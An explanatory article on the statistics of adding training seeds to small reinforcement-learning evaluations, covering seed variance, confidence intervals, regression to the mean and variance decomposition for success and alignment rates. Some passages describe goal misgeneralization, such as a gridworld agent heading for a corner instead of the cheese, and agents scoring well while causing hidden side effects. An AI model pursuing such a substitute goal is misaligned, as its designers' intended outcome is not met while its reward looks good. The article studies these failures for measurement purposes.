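# Adding seeds to small reinforcement-learning evaluations: how success and alignment rates shift, and how to judge the shift

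## Seeds, runs and the two rates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In research the environment is often a gridworld, a small board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time towards a goal. Training involves randomness at several points, so the same code can produce two quite different agents. Researchers therefore train several agents and average their scores. Because computing time costs money, small evaluations tend to use between three and ten agents.

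An average over so few agents is not very stable. If anyone later trains a few more, the average will move, and someone has to decide whether the change means anything. Adding new agents to a finished evaluation while leaving everything else unchanged can be called seed expansion, though the field has no established term for it. The decision is harder when the evaluation reports both how often the agent completes its task and how often it behaves as its designers intended, because the two rates can change by very different amounts.

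In a typical small evaluation, *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three agents for each task, froze them, and gave each one 20 test attempts. On the gridworld task, the agents succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, or 83%. One agent succeeded in 18 of its 20 attempts, and the other two together succeeded in 32 of 40. Whether 83% describes the training method or only these three agents depends on what differed between them.

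### What a seed changes

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. A seed is the number that starts the procedure, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A training seed determines the random choices made while an agent learns. An evaluation seed determines those made during testing, such as the maze layout or the agent's starting square. A run is one agent trained from one training seed, and an episode is one attempt at the task by a trained agent.

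A training seed usually affects three things. It sets the initial values of the neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It affects the agent's actions, many of which are chosen partly at random in order to explore. It also affects the order in which the agent learns from its experience, because the program often shuffles that experience first. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the starting weights to nature and the stream of experience to nurture. Differences in experience can compound, because what the agent has learned affects the training data it generates next.

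Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect with a simulated drone learning to hover. They trained five agents from one shared seed and five from different seeds, held everything else fixed, and tested all ten on the same 20 episodes. The five same-seed agents ended with identical weights and an identical score of 18.43. The other five averaged 18.08, and their scores typically differed from that average by 1.27, or about 7%. Since every agent faced the same test, all of that spread came from training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though, runs on graphics processors may differ slightly even when every random-number generator is seeded.

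How much of the training a seed affects depends on the set-up. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains language-model agents to do machine-learning work, and all of its runs start from the same already trained model, so the seed changes the order of the tasks and the sampling of attempts but not the initial weights. Three runs of one training method succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks. The spread is narrow, but it covers only the last stage of training, and repeating the earlier stage with new seeds might well widen it.

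Changing the evaluation seed instead tests the same trained policy under different conditions. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, keeps the two kinds of seed separate. A single seed, 42, governs initial weights, sampled actions and the order of experience, while a separate pool of a hundred seeds supplies the test worlds. *TANDEM* trains each method once per task and tests the result in all hundred worlds. This gives good evidence of how that one trained team copes with unfamiliar worlds, but not of how a second team, trained from seed 43, would have done, so the paper reports its comparisons as conditional on the single training seed.

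### Why 500 episodes are not 500 observations

If a researcher trains five agents and tests each for 100 episodes, the sample size is five. Episodes from one agent share that agent's weights, so if learning went badly in that run, all 100 episodes are affected. Treating the episodes as a sample of 500 is a mistake called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives an example from network research, where a student simulates a million data packets in one run and claims a million observations, but has only one experimental unit observed a million times. Krishnamachari recommends summarising each run by one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

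The right unit of analysis depends on the question. Patterson and colleagues distinguish an agent from an algorithm, the process that produces agents, and compare them to a single laboratory rat and its breed. Sending one rat through a maze a hundred times teaches us a lot about that rat but little about the breed. Someone who plans to use one particular trained agent can reasonably treat its episodes as the sample, but a researcher making a claim about a training method needs to train more agents.

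Practice in 2026 varies on this point. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on robot control, reports a sample size of three for experiments with three runs of 100 trials each. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses eight runs of 100 episodes and cautions that its intervals are over episodes, not seeds. Such intervals indicate how much the score might change if the same eight agents were tested again, but not how much it might change with eight new agents, which is what matters when adding seeds.

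### Success rate and alignment rate

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. It can also be calculated per run, as the share of runs that meet a criterion, such as the agent completing at least 80% of its episodes. The per-run rate shows how often training yields an acceptable agent, but it treats an agent that scores 79% the same as one that scores 5%.

The alignment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent pursues the intended goal, or keeps to a stated constraint, as judged by a criterion the researchers set in advance. The per-run alignment rate is calculated the same way as the per-run success rate.

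The idea of scoring success and alignment separately goes back at least to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses. Each environment has a visible reward that the agent learns from and a hidden performance function that the agent never observes and that also accounts for safety. In one environment, a box blocks the direct path to the goal, and an agent that pushes the box irreversibly into a corner incurs a hidden penalty but keeps its full visible reward. Unlike two separate rates, the hidden function combines achievement and safety, so an agent that harmlessly does nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely.

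An agent can also succeed while pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld in which a mouse earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. As long as the cheese stays there, the mouse reaches it either way and its success rate looks excellent. When the cheese is somewhere else, the same mouse navigates competently to the empty corner. With a standard training method, this happened unless roughly 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

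*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this kind of failure. The paper distinguishes it from a failure of capability, such as a mouse getting stuck behind a wall because it has lost its skill. The mouse in the empty corner is still skilled but behaves as though it had a different goal.

An alignment rate measured only in mazes with the cheese in the corner therefore cannot show whether an agent is pursuing the cheese or the corner, however many seeds are used. The test has to include situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put trained agents into small mazes containing two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects, and recorded which object the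 agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Researchers need a rule for handling the "neither" episodes. Counting them against alignment lowers the alignment rate even when the agent is merely incompetent, while excluding them leaves fewer episodes from which to calculate the rate. Either choice seems defensible, provided the researchers make it before they see the data.

### A worked example

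The following table uses invented numbers. A researcher trains five agents in a gridworld and tests each for 100 episodes. For each episode, the researcher records whether the agent reached the goal and whether it met the alignment criterion, for instance by keeping a box out of the corner. The researcher then trains and tests five more agents from new seeds, changing nothing else.

| | Success rate | Alignment rate |
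|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Run 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Run 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Run 4 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Run 5 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| **Mean of first batch** | **0.84** | **0.988** |
| Run 6 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Run 7 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Run 8 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Run 9 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Run 10 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| **Mean of new batch** | **0.78** | **0.798** |
| **Pooled mean, all ten runs** | **0.81** | **0.893** |

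The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one run's score from the mean over runs. Calculating it involves squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing the sum by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root. For success in the first batch, it is 0.096, or nearly 10 percentage points.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.096/√5 = 0.043. It estimates how far the average of five runs typically lies from the average over unlimited seeds. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which describes how much the agents really differ and is only estimated more accurately with extra runs. Papers write "±" in front of either. Haridevan and colleagues report standard deviations, whereas the tables in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson,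 Islam and colleagues, 2017) report standard errors over five runs. A reader must multiply those standard errors by √5, about 2.2, before comparing them with the standard deviations.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured average. If the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a new range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average. With few runs, the distance from the average to each end of the interval is usually calculated as the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, so having very few runs makes the interval much wider. For success in the first batch, the interval is 0.84 ± 0.12, or 0.72 to 0.96. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would have given 0.84 ± 0.03, which is almost four times too narrow.

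For alignment in the first batch, the same formula gives a range of 0.972 to 1.004. No rate can exceed 1, so the upper limit suggests that a formula designed for roughly bell-shaped scores fits badly when every run's rate is close to 1.

Success fell by 6 percentage points, from 84% in the first batch of runs to 78% in the new one, with low scores scattered over several runs. Alignment fell by 19 points, almost all of it due to run 7. The other four new runs average 98.5% alignment, close to the first batch. Run 7 also has the highest success rate of the five new runs, so a researcher who looked only at success would have picked it as the best. If each run is instead counted as a pass or a fail, with a pass mark of 80% for both rates, the two falls look the same size, because success drops from four passing runs out of five to three and alignment from five to four.

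A gap between two batches can arise by chance, so it does not by itself show that anything has changed. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents with identical settings, split them into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves differed drastically. The 6-point fall in success looks like ordinary scatter, though with five runs per batch, scatter could easily mask a real decline of that size. Judging by the tiny spread of the first batch, the 19-point fall in alignment looks far too large to be chance. But the method may always have produced an occasional agent like run 7 that the first five seeds happened to miss.

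## How far a rate moves when the seeds are doubled

In the worked example, the average success rate was 84% over the first five runs, 78% over the next five and 81% over all ten. We can calculate how far such averages usually move when the training stays the same.

### The expected shift

Let V be the variance of one run's score, meaning the square of its standard deviation. V has two parts, one from the training seeds and one from the test episodes. If an agent completes a share p of its episodes in the long run, and the researcher tests it on m independent episodes, the second part is p(1 − p)/m. So:

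V = between-seed variance + p(1 − p)/m

In the example, p is about 0.84 and m is 100, so the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/m, is 0.0013. The five measured scores have a standard deviation, s, of 0.096, or a variance of 0.0093, which already includes the sampling variance. Subtracting it leaves a between-seed variance of 0.0079, or a standard deviation of 0.089. Even unlimited testing of each agent would therefore reduce s only from 0.096 to 0.089.

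Now suppose the researcher has n runs at first and N in total after adding seeds. The pooled mean weights each batch by its number of runs, so it lies a fraction (N − n)/N of the way from the first batch's mean to the new batch's mean. The two batches share no runs, so the variance of the gap between their means is the sum of their separate variances, V/n + V/(N − n). Multiplying this by the square of (N − n)/N and simplifying gives:

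variance of the shift in the pooled mean = V(1/n − 1/N)

When the seeds are doubled, N = 2n, so the shift has variance V/(2n) and standard deviation s/√(2n). For the success rate, this standard deviation is 0.096/√10 = 0.030, or 3 percentage points, and the pooled mean actually moved by 3 points.

This "expected shift" is a typical size, and the actual shift can be larger. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one doubling in three moves the mean by more than this, and about one in twenty moves it by more than twice as much. The variance formula doesn't require bell-shaped scores, only independent runs of the same unchanged process. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that scores are often skewed and heavy-tailed, which can make very large moves more common than the bell curve suggests.

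The following table gives the expected shift in percentage points for some common batch sizes.

| Doubling | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 seeds | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 5 to 10 seeds | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 to 20 seeds | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Real experiments show spreads similar to those in all three columns. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds when training language models, which is close to the left-hand column. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent on a gridworld task, with 30 seeds each. One kind averaged 84.0% success with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and the other averaged 58.9% with 8.2 points. Both standard deviations are close to the middle column. The right-hand column fits one of the robot tasks in *RE-0* (2026),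 where three training seeds gave 50, 33 and 33 successes in 50 attempts each.

Anyone applying the formula to a published standard deviation should check what it measures and how the paper calculated it. The formula needs the spread between independent runs, which Verma distinguishes from the variation between successive checkpoints (saved copies of an agent) within one run and from the uncertainty due to a finite test set. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trains agents to operate software, gives a standard deviation of 0.35 for five runs that scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. That figure comes from dividing by the number of runs, whereas dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, gives 0.39.

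A bigger problem is that a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. For normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate after five runs, and from about half to more than six times the estimate after three. If s were known, a shift of more than twice the expected size would occur about 5% of the time. It should occur about 12% of the time when s is estimated from five runs, and 18% when it is estimated from three.

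*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports an experiment that went from three seeds to six, and gives the result of every run. The experiment trained models on two answer keys, one written by a language model and one "oracle" key that served as the standard of correctness. It measured how often the trained models gave valid answers, and the rate of "reward pollution", which should be low. The table below compares the shift expected from the first three runs with the actual shift, in percentage points.

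| | Standard deviation, first three runs | Expected shift | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, model-written key | 3.7 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Reward pollution, model-written key | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Valid answers, oracle key | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Reward pollution, oracle key | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.10 |

Both rates moved much less than expected with the model-written key and about twice as far as expected with the oracle key, though even those shifts were very small. The two rates tend to be correlated, so the table's four shifts are closer to two independent observations than four, and both are consistent with chance.

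### Why the pooled result hides half of the change

When the second batch of seeds is the same size as the first, the pooled mean moves from the first result by half the difference between the batches, because the first batch still makes up half the data. In the worked example, success was 6 points lower in the second batch and alignment 19 points lower, so the pooled rates fell by 3 and 9.5 points.

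We can compare either the two separate batches or the pooled mean with the original mean, as long as we judge each difference against its own expected size. The gap between two separate batches of n runs has a standard deviation of s√(2/n), which is twice the expected shift in the pooled mean. For the success rate, this standard deviation is 6.1 points, and the observed gap is 6. Judging the 3-point shift in the pooled mean against the 6.1 points for separate batches would make the agreement look twice as good as it is.

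The pooled mean moves less when the new batch is small relative to the original. Adding two runs to an original five moves it by only two-sevenths of the difference between the two batches' means, and adding one run to ten moves it by an eleventh. A pooled result can therefore look stable even when the new runs differ greatly from the old ones. A reader can recover the new batch's mean from a paper that gives only the first and pooled results. After a doubling, the new batch's mean is twice the pooled mean minus the first mean, so a first mean of 84 and a pooled mean of 81 give 2 × 81 − 84 = 78.

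Comparing separate batches can also suggest a difference that isn't real. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared five runs each of two algorithms on a simulated running task. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, which means that equally good algorithms would show a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The difference was significant at the usual 5% threshold, but the two algorithms were in fact equally good.

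After the seeds are doubled, the pooled mean is typically as far from the long-run average as it has just moved. Both distances have the same standard deviation, s/√(2n), where n is the original number of seeds and s is the standard deviation across seeds. The two distances are uncorrelated, so a pooled mean that barely moved is, on average, no closer to the long-run average than one that moved a lot. The extra runs improve the estimate whether or not they agree with the old ones.

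### What the extra runs buy

Doubling the seeds divides the standard error by √2, a fall of 29%. The 95% confidence interval usually narrows by more than that, because the t multiplier also shrinks as the estimate of the standard deviation, s, becomes more reliable. If s stays the same, the interval narrows as follows.

| Doubling | t multiplier | Fall in standard error | Fall in width of 95% interval |
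|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 seeds | 4.30 to 2.57 | 29% | 58% |
| 5 to 10 seeds | 2.78 to 2.26 | 29% | 42% |
| 10 to 20 seeds | 2.26 to 2.09 | 29% | 35% |

The first few extra seeds therefore narrow the interval by an unusually large amount. In the worked example, the interval for success goes from 84% ± 12 points to 81% ± 7.5 points, a 37% reduction in width. The reduction would have been 42% if s had stayed at 0.096, but the new runs were slightly more scattered and raised it to 0.105.

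Measured intervals narrow much as the t formula predicts. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 seeds of eight training methods on eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits. Half the width of the 95% interval, as a percentage of the mean score, fell on average from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five. This is a 45% drop, compared with 50% from the t formula and 23% from the standard error alone. With far more seeds, the t multiplier barely changes, so the interval narrows almost entirely with the square root of the number of seeds. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026), a paper on probabilistic inference, went from 100 seeds to 1,000 for each of five models, and the standard errors fell by factors of 2.7 to 3.3, close to the theoretical √10, or 3.16.

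A narrower interval makes real differences easier to detect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared its method with rivals on one noisy task, but five seeds were too few to separate them. The paper then estimated the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, by repeatedly resampling the observed results with the rivals' worst-case scores multiplied by 1.5. The estimated power was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen, a gain of 36 points from the first five extra seeds and 15 from the next five. In the actual fifteen-seed comparison, the method differed clearly from every rival. The power estimates are fairly rough because resampling five runs cannot produce any kind of outcome that those runs missed.

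### Why an interval can get wider

Adding seeds can widen the interval, because the researcher re-estimates s from the larger set of runs. A large enough rise in s outweighs the smaller multiplier and the larger number of runs. The interval widens if s rises by a factor of more than about 1.7 when going from five seeds to ten, or more than about 2.4 when going from three to six.

Even if scores are normally distributed and the training doesn't change, the interval around the mean should widen in about one in ten doublings from three to six seeds, and about one in twelve from five to ten. This usually happens because the first few runs agreed closely by chance, which made their interval too narrow. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the first three runs with the oracle key gave valid answers at rates of 91.1% to 91.4%, but one of the three added runs scored 90.4%. The interval went from ±0.38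 points with three seeds to ±0.39 with six. Tomilin and colleagues also found wider intervals at 20 seeds than at three on two of their eight tasks.

The alignment rate in the worked example is an extreme case. Its first five runs had a standard deviation of 0.013, so the expected shift was 0.4 points, but the pooled mean moved by 9.5 points and its interval widened from ±1.6 points to ±21. The extra seeds showed, without making the measurement worse, that the first five runs gave little information about rare failures. The formula for the expected shift fails here because it uses the standard deviation of the first five runs, which excludes run 7.

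### Rates that count whole runs

A per-run rate based on five runs can only be a multiple of 20%, because each run counts for 20 percentage points. Doubling to ten runs reduces that to 10 points.

The same formula applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, but s is much larger. If a share q of runs passes in the long run, a single verdict has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For q = 0.8 this is 0.40, so the expected shift from five seeds to ten is 0.40/√10, or about 13 points. In the worked example, with the 80% pass mark, the success verdicts went from four passes in five to seven in ten. This 10-point fall is slightly smaller than expected, although the per-episode average for the same agents moved by only 3 points. A single tolerance for both kinds of rate would be either far too strict for the verdicts or far too lax for the averages.

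Verdicts can also change without any new training. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as acquired once the agent's success rate on 32 test maps passed a threshold at two successive checkpoints. By this rule, 26 of the stronger agent's 30 runs acquired the task. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the saved checkpoints with new evaluation seeds, and the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. When a run scores near the threshold, a small difference in score can reverse the verdict for the whole run.

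If all five runs in the first batch pass, the estimated standard deviation is zero and so is the expected shift, which is wrong. A method that passes 80% of the time in the long run will pass all five runs in about a third of first batches (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and adding seeds can then only lower the pooled rate or leave it at 100%.

### Why impressive first results tend to fall

A first batch of seeds is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so adding seeds is as likely to raise the rate as to lower it. This is no longer true when someone follows up a result because it was high. A measured average reflects both the method's real quality and luck, and unusually high results tend to have had good luck. Luck in the new seeds averages zero, so the new batch will probably score lower. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean.

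Suppose a researcher tries five equally good methods with five seeds each, and each method's average has a standard error of 4.3 points, as in the worked example. The highest of the five averages should exceed the true rate by about 5 points, or by about 6.6 points with ten methods. The winner's second batch of five seeds should therefore average that much lower, and the pooled rate should fall by half as much, even though nothing went wrong. If the methods differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real and the expected fall is smaller.

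*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind, in which a language model rewrote parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm to produce up to 240 candidate programs for each task. Short training runs screened out most of them, and the five finalists received full training with three seeds each. The program with the highest score became the champion. Luck could greatly affect that choice, since on one robot task the same program earned returns (total rewards) of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with its three seeds.

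Li and colleagues later trained and tested the champions again on nine tasks. The champions scored lower than they had at selection on seven tasks and higher on two. The falls ranged from 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 roughly marks top performance on the task. Seven falls in nine is not strong evidence by itself, since a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in nine tosses about 9% of the time. But Li and colleagues had reason to expect lower scores, because each champion had won by scoring highest. They reported the new results instead of the selection scores. Their protocol specifies the same three seed numbers for nearly all full training runs, so different seeds might well have produced larger falls.

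Luck in a score can come from the test or from the training, and each calls for a different check. Verma picked a checkpoint of a search agent that answered 66.7% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 41.7% on another, using about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, so a larger test was enough to reveal the luck.

*RE-0* reports that the first agent trained for the task that involved a spill completed all 50 of its attempts, up from 34 of 50 before training. Its high success rate held up on a fresh set of test seeds, where it completed 49 of 50 attempts. But two more agents, trained on identical data with new training seeds, completed only 33 attempts each, no better than before training. The training method was unreliable and the first agent was a lucky result, which a larger test of that agent would not have revealed.

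Regression to the mean can also raise a rate. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* emphasized an agent that scored 0 out of 14. In the five-seed replication, the same training gave an average of 0.53. When a first batch is reported because its result was alarmingly bad, the rate should be expected to improve with more seeds, and that improvement is not evidence that anything was fixed.

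When a researcher has selected the first batch for its score, the new batch alone gives an unbiased estimate of the method's true rate, while the pooled mean keeps half of the first batch's upward bias. The first batch can still be useful, because the mean of ten runs varies less than the mean of five. In the case of five equally good methods, the winner's pooled mean typically misses the true rate by about 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the new batch's mean. But the pooled mean tends to be too high, and readers can only allow for this if the researcher reports both batches and says how the first was chosen.

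## Finding where the variation comes from

Training another agent usually takes more compute than any other step in a small evaluation, and it reduces only part of the uncertainty in the measured rate. The rate can also be imprecise because the test was short, it covered few maps, or every agent learned from the same batch of data. Researchers who have saved their trained agents can find out which of these matters most before training more.

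### The four parts of an outcome

Suppose that several agents, each from a different training seed, all attempt the same test maps, and that each agent attempts each map more than once. Reveron-Fonseca analyses such results with a model from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used to separate the sources of error in test scores. Each episode counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the model splits that outcome into a sum:

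outcome = overall rate + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + noise

The seed effect is how much better or worse than average one agent is across all maps. The map effect is how much easier or harder one map is for every agent. The seed-by-map effect is how much a particular map suits one agent better than another. Noise is the variation left when the same agent replays the same map, for instance because it picks its actions partly at random. Statisticians call the model crossed because every agent plays every map.

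Each effect averages zero and has its own variance. With S seeds, M maps and R repeats of each map, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the mean = seed/S + seed-by-map/(S × M) + noise/(S × M × R) + map/M

Here "seed", "map" and so on stand for the four variances. Adding maps or repeats doesn't reduce the seed term, which shrinks only with new training runs, and adding seeds doesn't reduce the map term.

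The map term matters only for claims about maps in general. Seed expansion keeps the original test maps, so a hard map lowers the scores of old and new agents alike and can't make the two batches differ. Dropping the map term and setting S to 1 gives V, the variance of a single run's score.

### Replaying saved agents

Playing each map once isn't enough to separate noise from the seed-by-map effect. Running each saved agent again on the same maps, with new evaluation seeds and unchanged weights, solves this because any difference between two runs of one agent on one map must be noise.

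The other parts follow by subtraction. For each part, the researcher calculates a mean square, which measures the scatter of a set of averages on a common scale. Then:

- noise = mean square within each agent-and-map pair
- seed-by-map = (mean square for seed-by-map − mean square within pairs) / R
- seed = (mean square for seeds − mean square for seed-by-map) / (M × R)
- map = (mean square for maps − mean square for seed-by-map) / (S × R)

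Each subtraction removes the scatter that would appear even if the effect being estimated were zero. An estimate can come out negative by chance, in which case Reveron-Fonseca reports it as zero.

A researcher who has only each agent's total score can use a simpler version. Let W be the average variance between replays of the same agent, and B the variance between agents after averaging each agent's R replays. The real variance between agents is B − W/R. If W is 0.002 and B is 0.005 with three replays per agent, the real variance is 0.0043. Noise then makes up 0.002/(0.0043 + 0.002), or about 32%, of the variance between agents that are each tested once.

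Replays are informative only if something random can change between them. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that always chose their top-rated action in a version of the video game Breakout with no randomness. Every episode from the same starting position would have been identical, so they used a hundred different starting positions. Perfect agreement between replays shows that a test is repeatable, but the test may still cover too few situations.

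### A gridworld result taken apart

In Reveron-Fonseca's task, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid must pick up a red ball within 32 steps and ignore a green key. It sees only the 25 squares in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory on the same 30 seeds, tested each agent once on 64 maps, and then replayed the maps three times with new evaluation seeds.

The replays gave average success rates of 83.9% with memory and 58.7% without, almost the same as the original 84.0% and 58.9%, so a single test was unbiased. But it was noisy. Scores from two replays of the same agents had a correlation of only 0.81 with memory and 0.70 without. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds with memory, 37% without, and 25% for the gap between the two. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between seeds, which more replays could not have removed.

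For the memory-free agents, the variances per episode were 0.0032 for seed, 0.0911 for map, 0.0184 for seed-by-map and 0.1313 for noise. The importance of each part depends on its size after averaging over the maps in a test. Noise is the largest per episode, but averaging over 64 maps divides it by 64, to 0.0021, while the seed variance stays at 0.0032.

The following table gives the standard error of the average success rate in percentage points, using the formula and these variances. It starts from five seeds, 64 maps and one episode per map.

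| Design | For a fixed set of maps | For maps in general |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds, 64 maps, one episode each | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Twice as many seeds | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Twice as many maps | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Twice as many episodes per map | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Doubling the seeds helps most for claims about a fixed set of maps, while claims about maps in general benefit more from doubling the maps. Estimating the memory-free agents' success rate on maps in general to within ±5 points would take about 140 maps even with unlimited seeds, so 64 maps are too few. To estimate the gap between the two kinds of agent to within ±5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds for the fixed maps but 178 seeds for maps in general.

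For the memory-free agents, the quick estimate of sampling variance, p(1 − p)/m, is 0.0038, almost twice the measured noise of 0.0021. It is too high because it assumes a fresh random sample of maps for each agent, whereas all the agents here faced the same easy and hard maps. Using it would have attributed about two-thirds of the variance between seeds to noise, instead of 37%.

By contrast, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the yes/no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, which is why replaying the checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Even a fully trained agent's score on the 32 maps used for the verdict typically moves by about 5 points from noise alone, enough to carry many agents across the 75% pass mark. The 76% is rough because the interval for the variance due to seeds extends down to zero.

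The next table gives the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between the two kinds of agent. Each seed requires two training runs, one for each kind of agent.

| | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, one test per agent | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Success rate, three tests per agent | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| "Acquired" verdict, one test per agent | 24 | 93 | 369 |
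| "Acquired" verdict, three tests per agent | 12 | 46 | 183 |

Testing each agent two more times halves the number of seeds needed for the verdict, but only reduces the number needed to detect a 10-point gap in success from 11 to nine. In this experiment, training a memory-free agent took 4.7 minutes, while replaying all of its saved checkpoints three times took about one minute. Because replays take so much less time than training, they can be worth running even when seeds are the larger source of variation.

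A measure can be precise even when noise makes up a large share of its variance. Reveron-Fonseca also calculated the average success rate over the whole of training, and for the memory-free agents 75% of its variance between seeds was noise. The share was high because these agents learned at almost the same pace, which left very little variance of any kind. Detecting a 5-point gap in this measure therefore takes only nine seeds. But the two kinds of agent differed by only 5.8 points on it, compared with 25.1 points on final success, so it didn't really make them easier to tell apart.

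Some errors would not show up with any number of seeds, maps or replays. The agent with memory won on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the 25-point gap was reliable. But most of the advantage came from knowing the time, even though it looked like the value of memory. In a second experiment on new maps, a memory-free agent of the same size came within 3.3 points once it received the current time step as an input.

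### Short tests and long tests

The noise share depends heavily on the length of the test. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of robot controller to put a ball in a basket by imitating human demonstrations, and tested each controller on ten arrangements of the balls. In twelve cases, Cowling repeated the test with the same controller and the same ten arrangements. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10, and the outcome changed in 40 of the 120 pairs of attempts. If each attempt had succeeded or failed independently at the controller's average success rate, the expected number of changes would have been 44.

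Cowling then compared the variance between training runs with the variance that coin flips would produce. For three of the four kinds of controller, it was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large, so chance in the test could account for roughly 60% to 80% of it. For the fourth, Diffusion Policy, it was 3.0 times as large, which suggests real differences between runs. But repeated tests of the same Diffusion Policy controller also varied 2.2 times as much as coin flips would, so some of the excess may come from changing conditions on the day of the test rather than from training. With ten attempts per controller, only very large seed effects would stand out from chance.

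Tests of language models can be just as short. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the evaluation seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and the spread was largest on two benchmarks with 30 and 40 questions, where a single question is worth about 3 points. The models were not retrained between tests, so the spread was entirely evaluation noise. They recommend averaging at least ten tests, which takes far less compute than training ten models.

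With a longer test, training can be the larger source of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions. They repeated one training configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The questions were the same each time, and the model always gave its top-rated answer, so the 7.7-point range came from training. That range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had been interpreting. They report that this check overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

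Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as about twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 points between the seeds. Unlike the variation between seeds, the sampling error comes from which 1,000 questions were drawn, so it plays the same role as the map term and would affect all three models alike.

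The study is a useful warning, but its numbers are not useful for other evaluations, because it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples instead of rewards. It also had only three seeds, so the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The amount of training noise also depended on what the researchers measured. Across the three seeds, the share of answers that missed the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%, while the typical share of Greek in the model's reasoning was 100% for all three. An evaluation that reports both success and alignment therefore needs to break down the variation separately for each rate.

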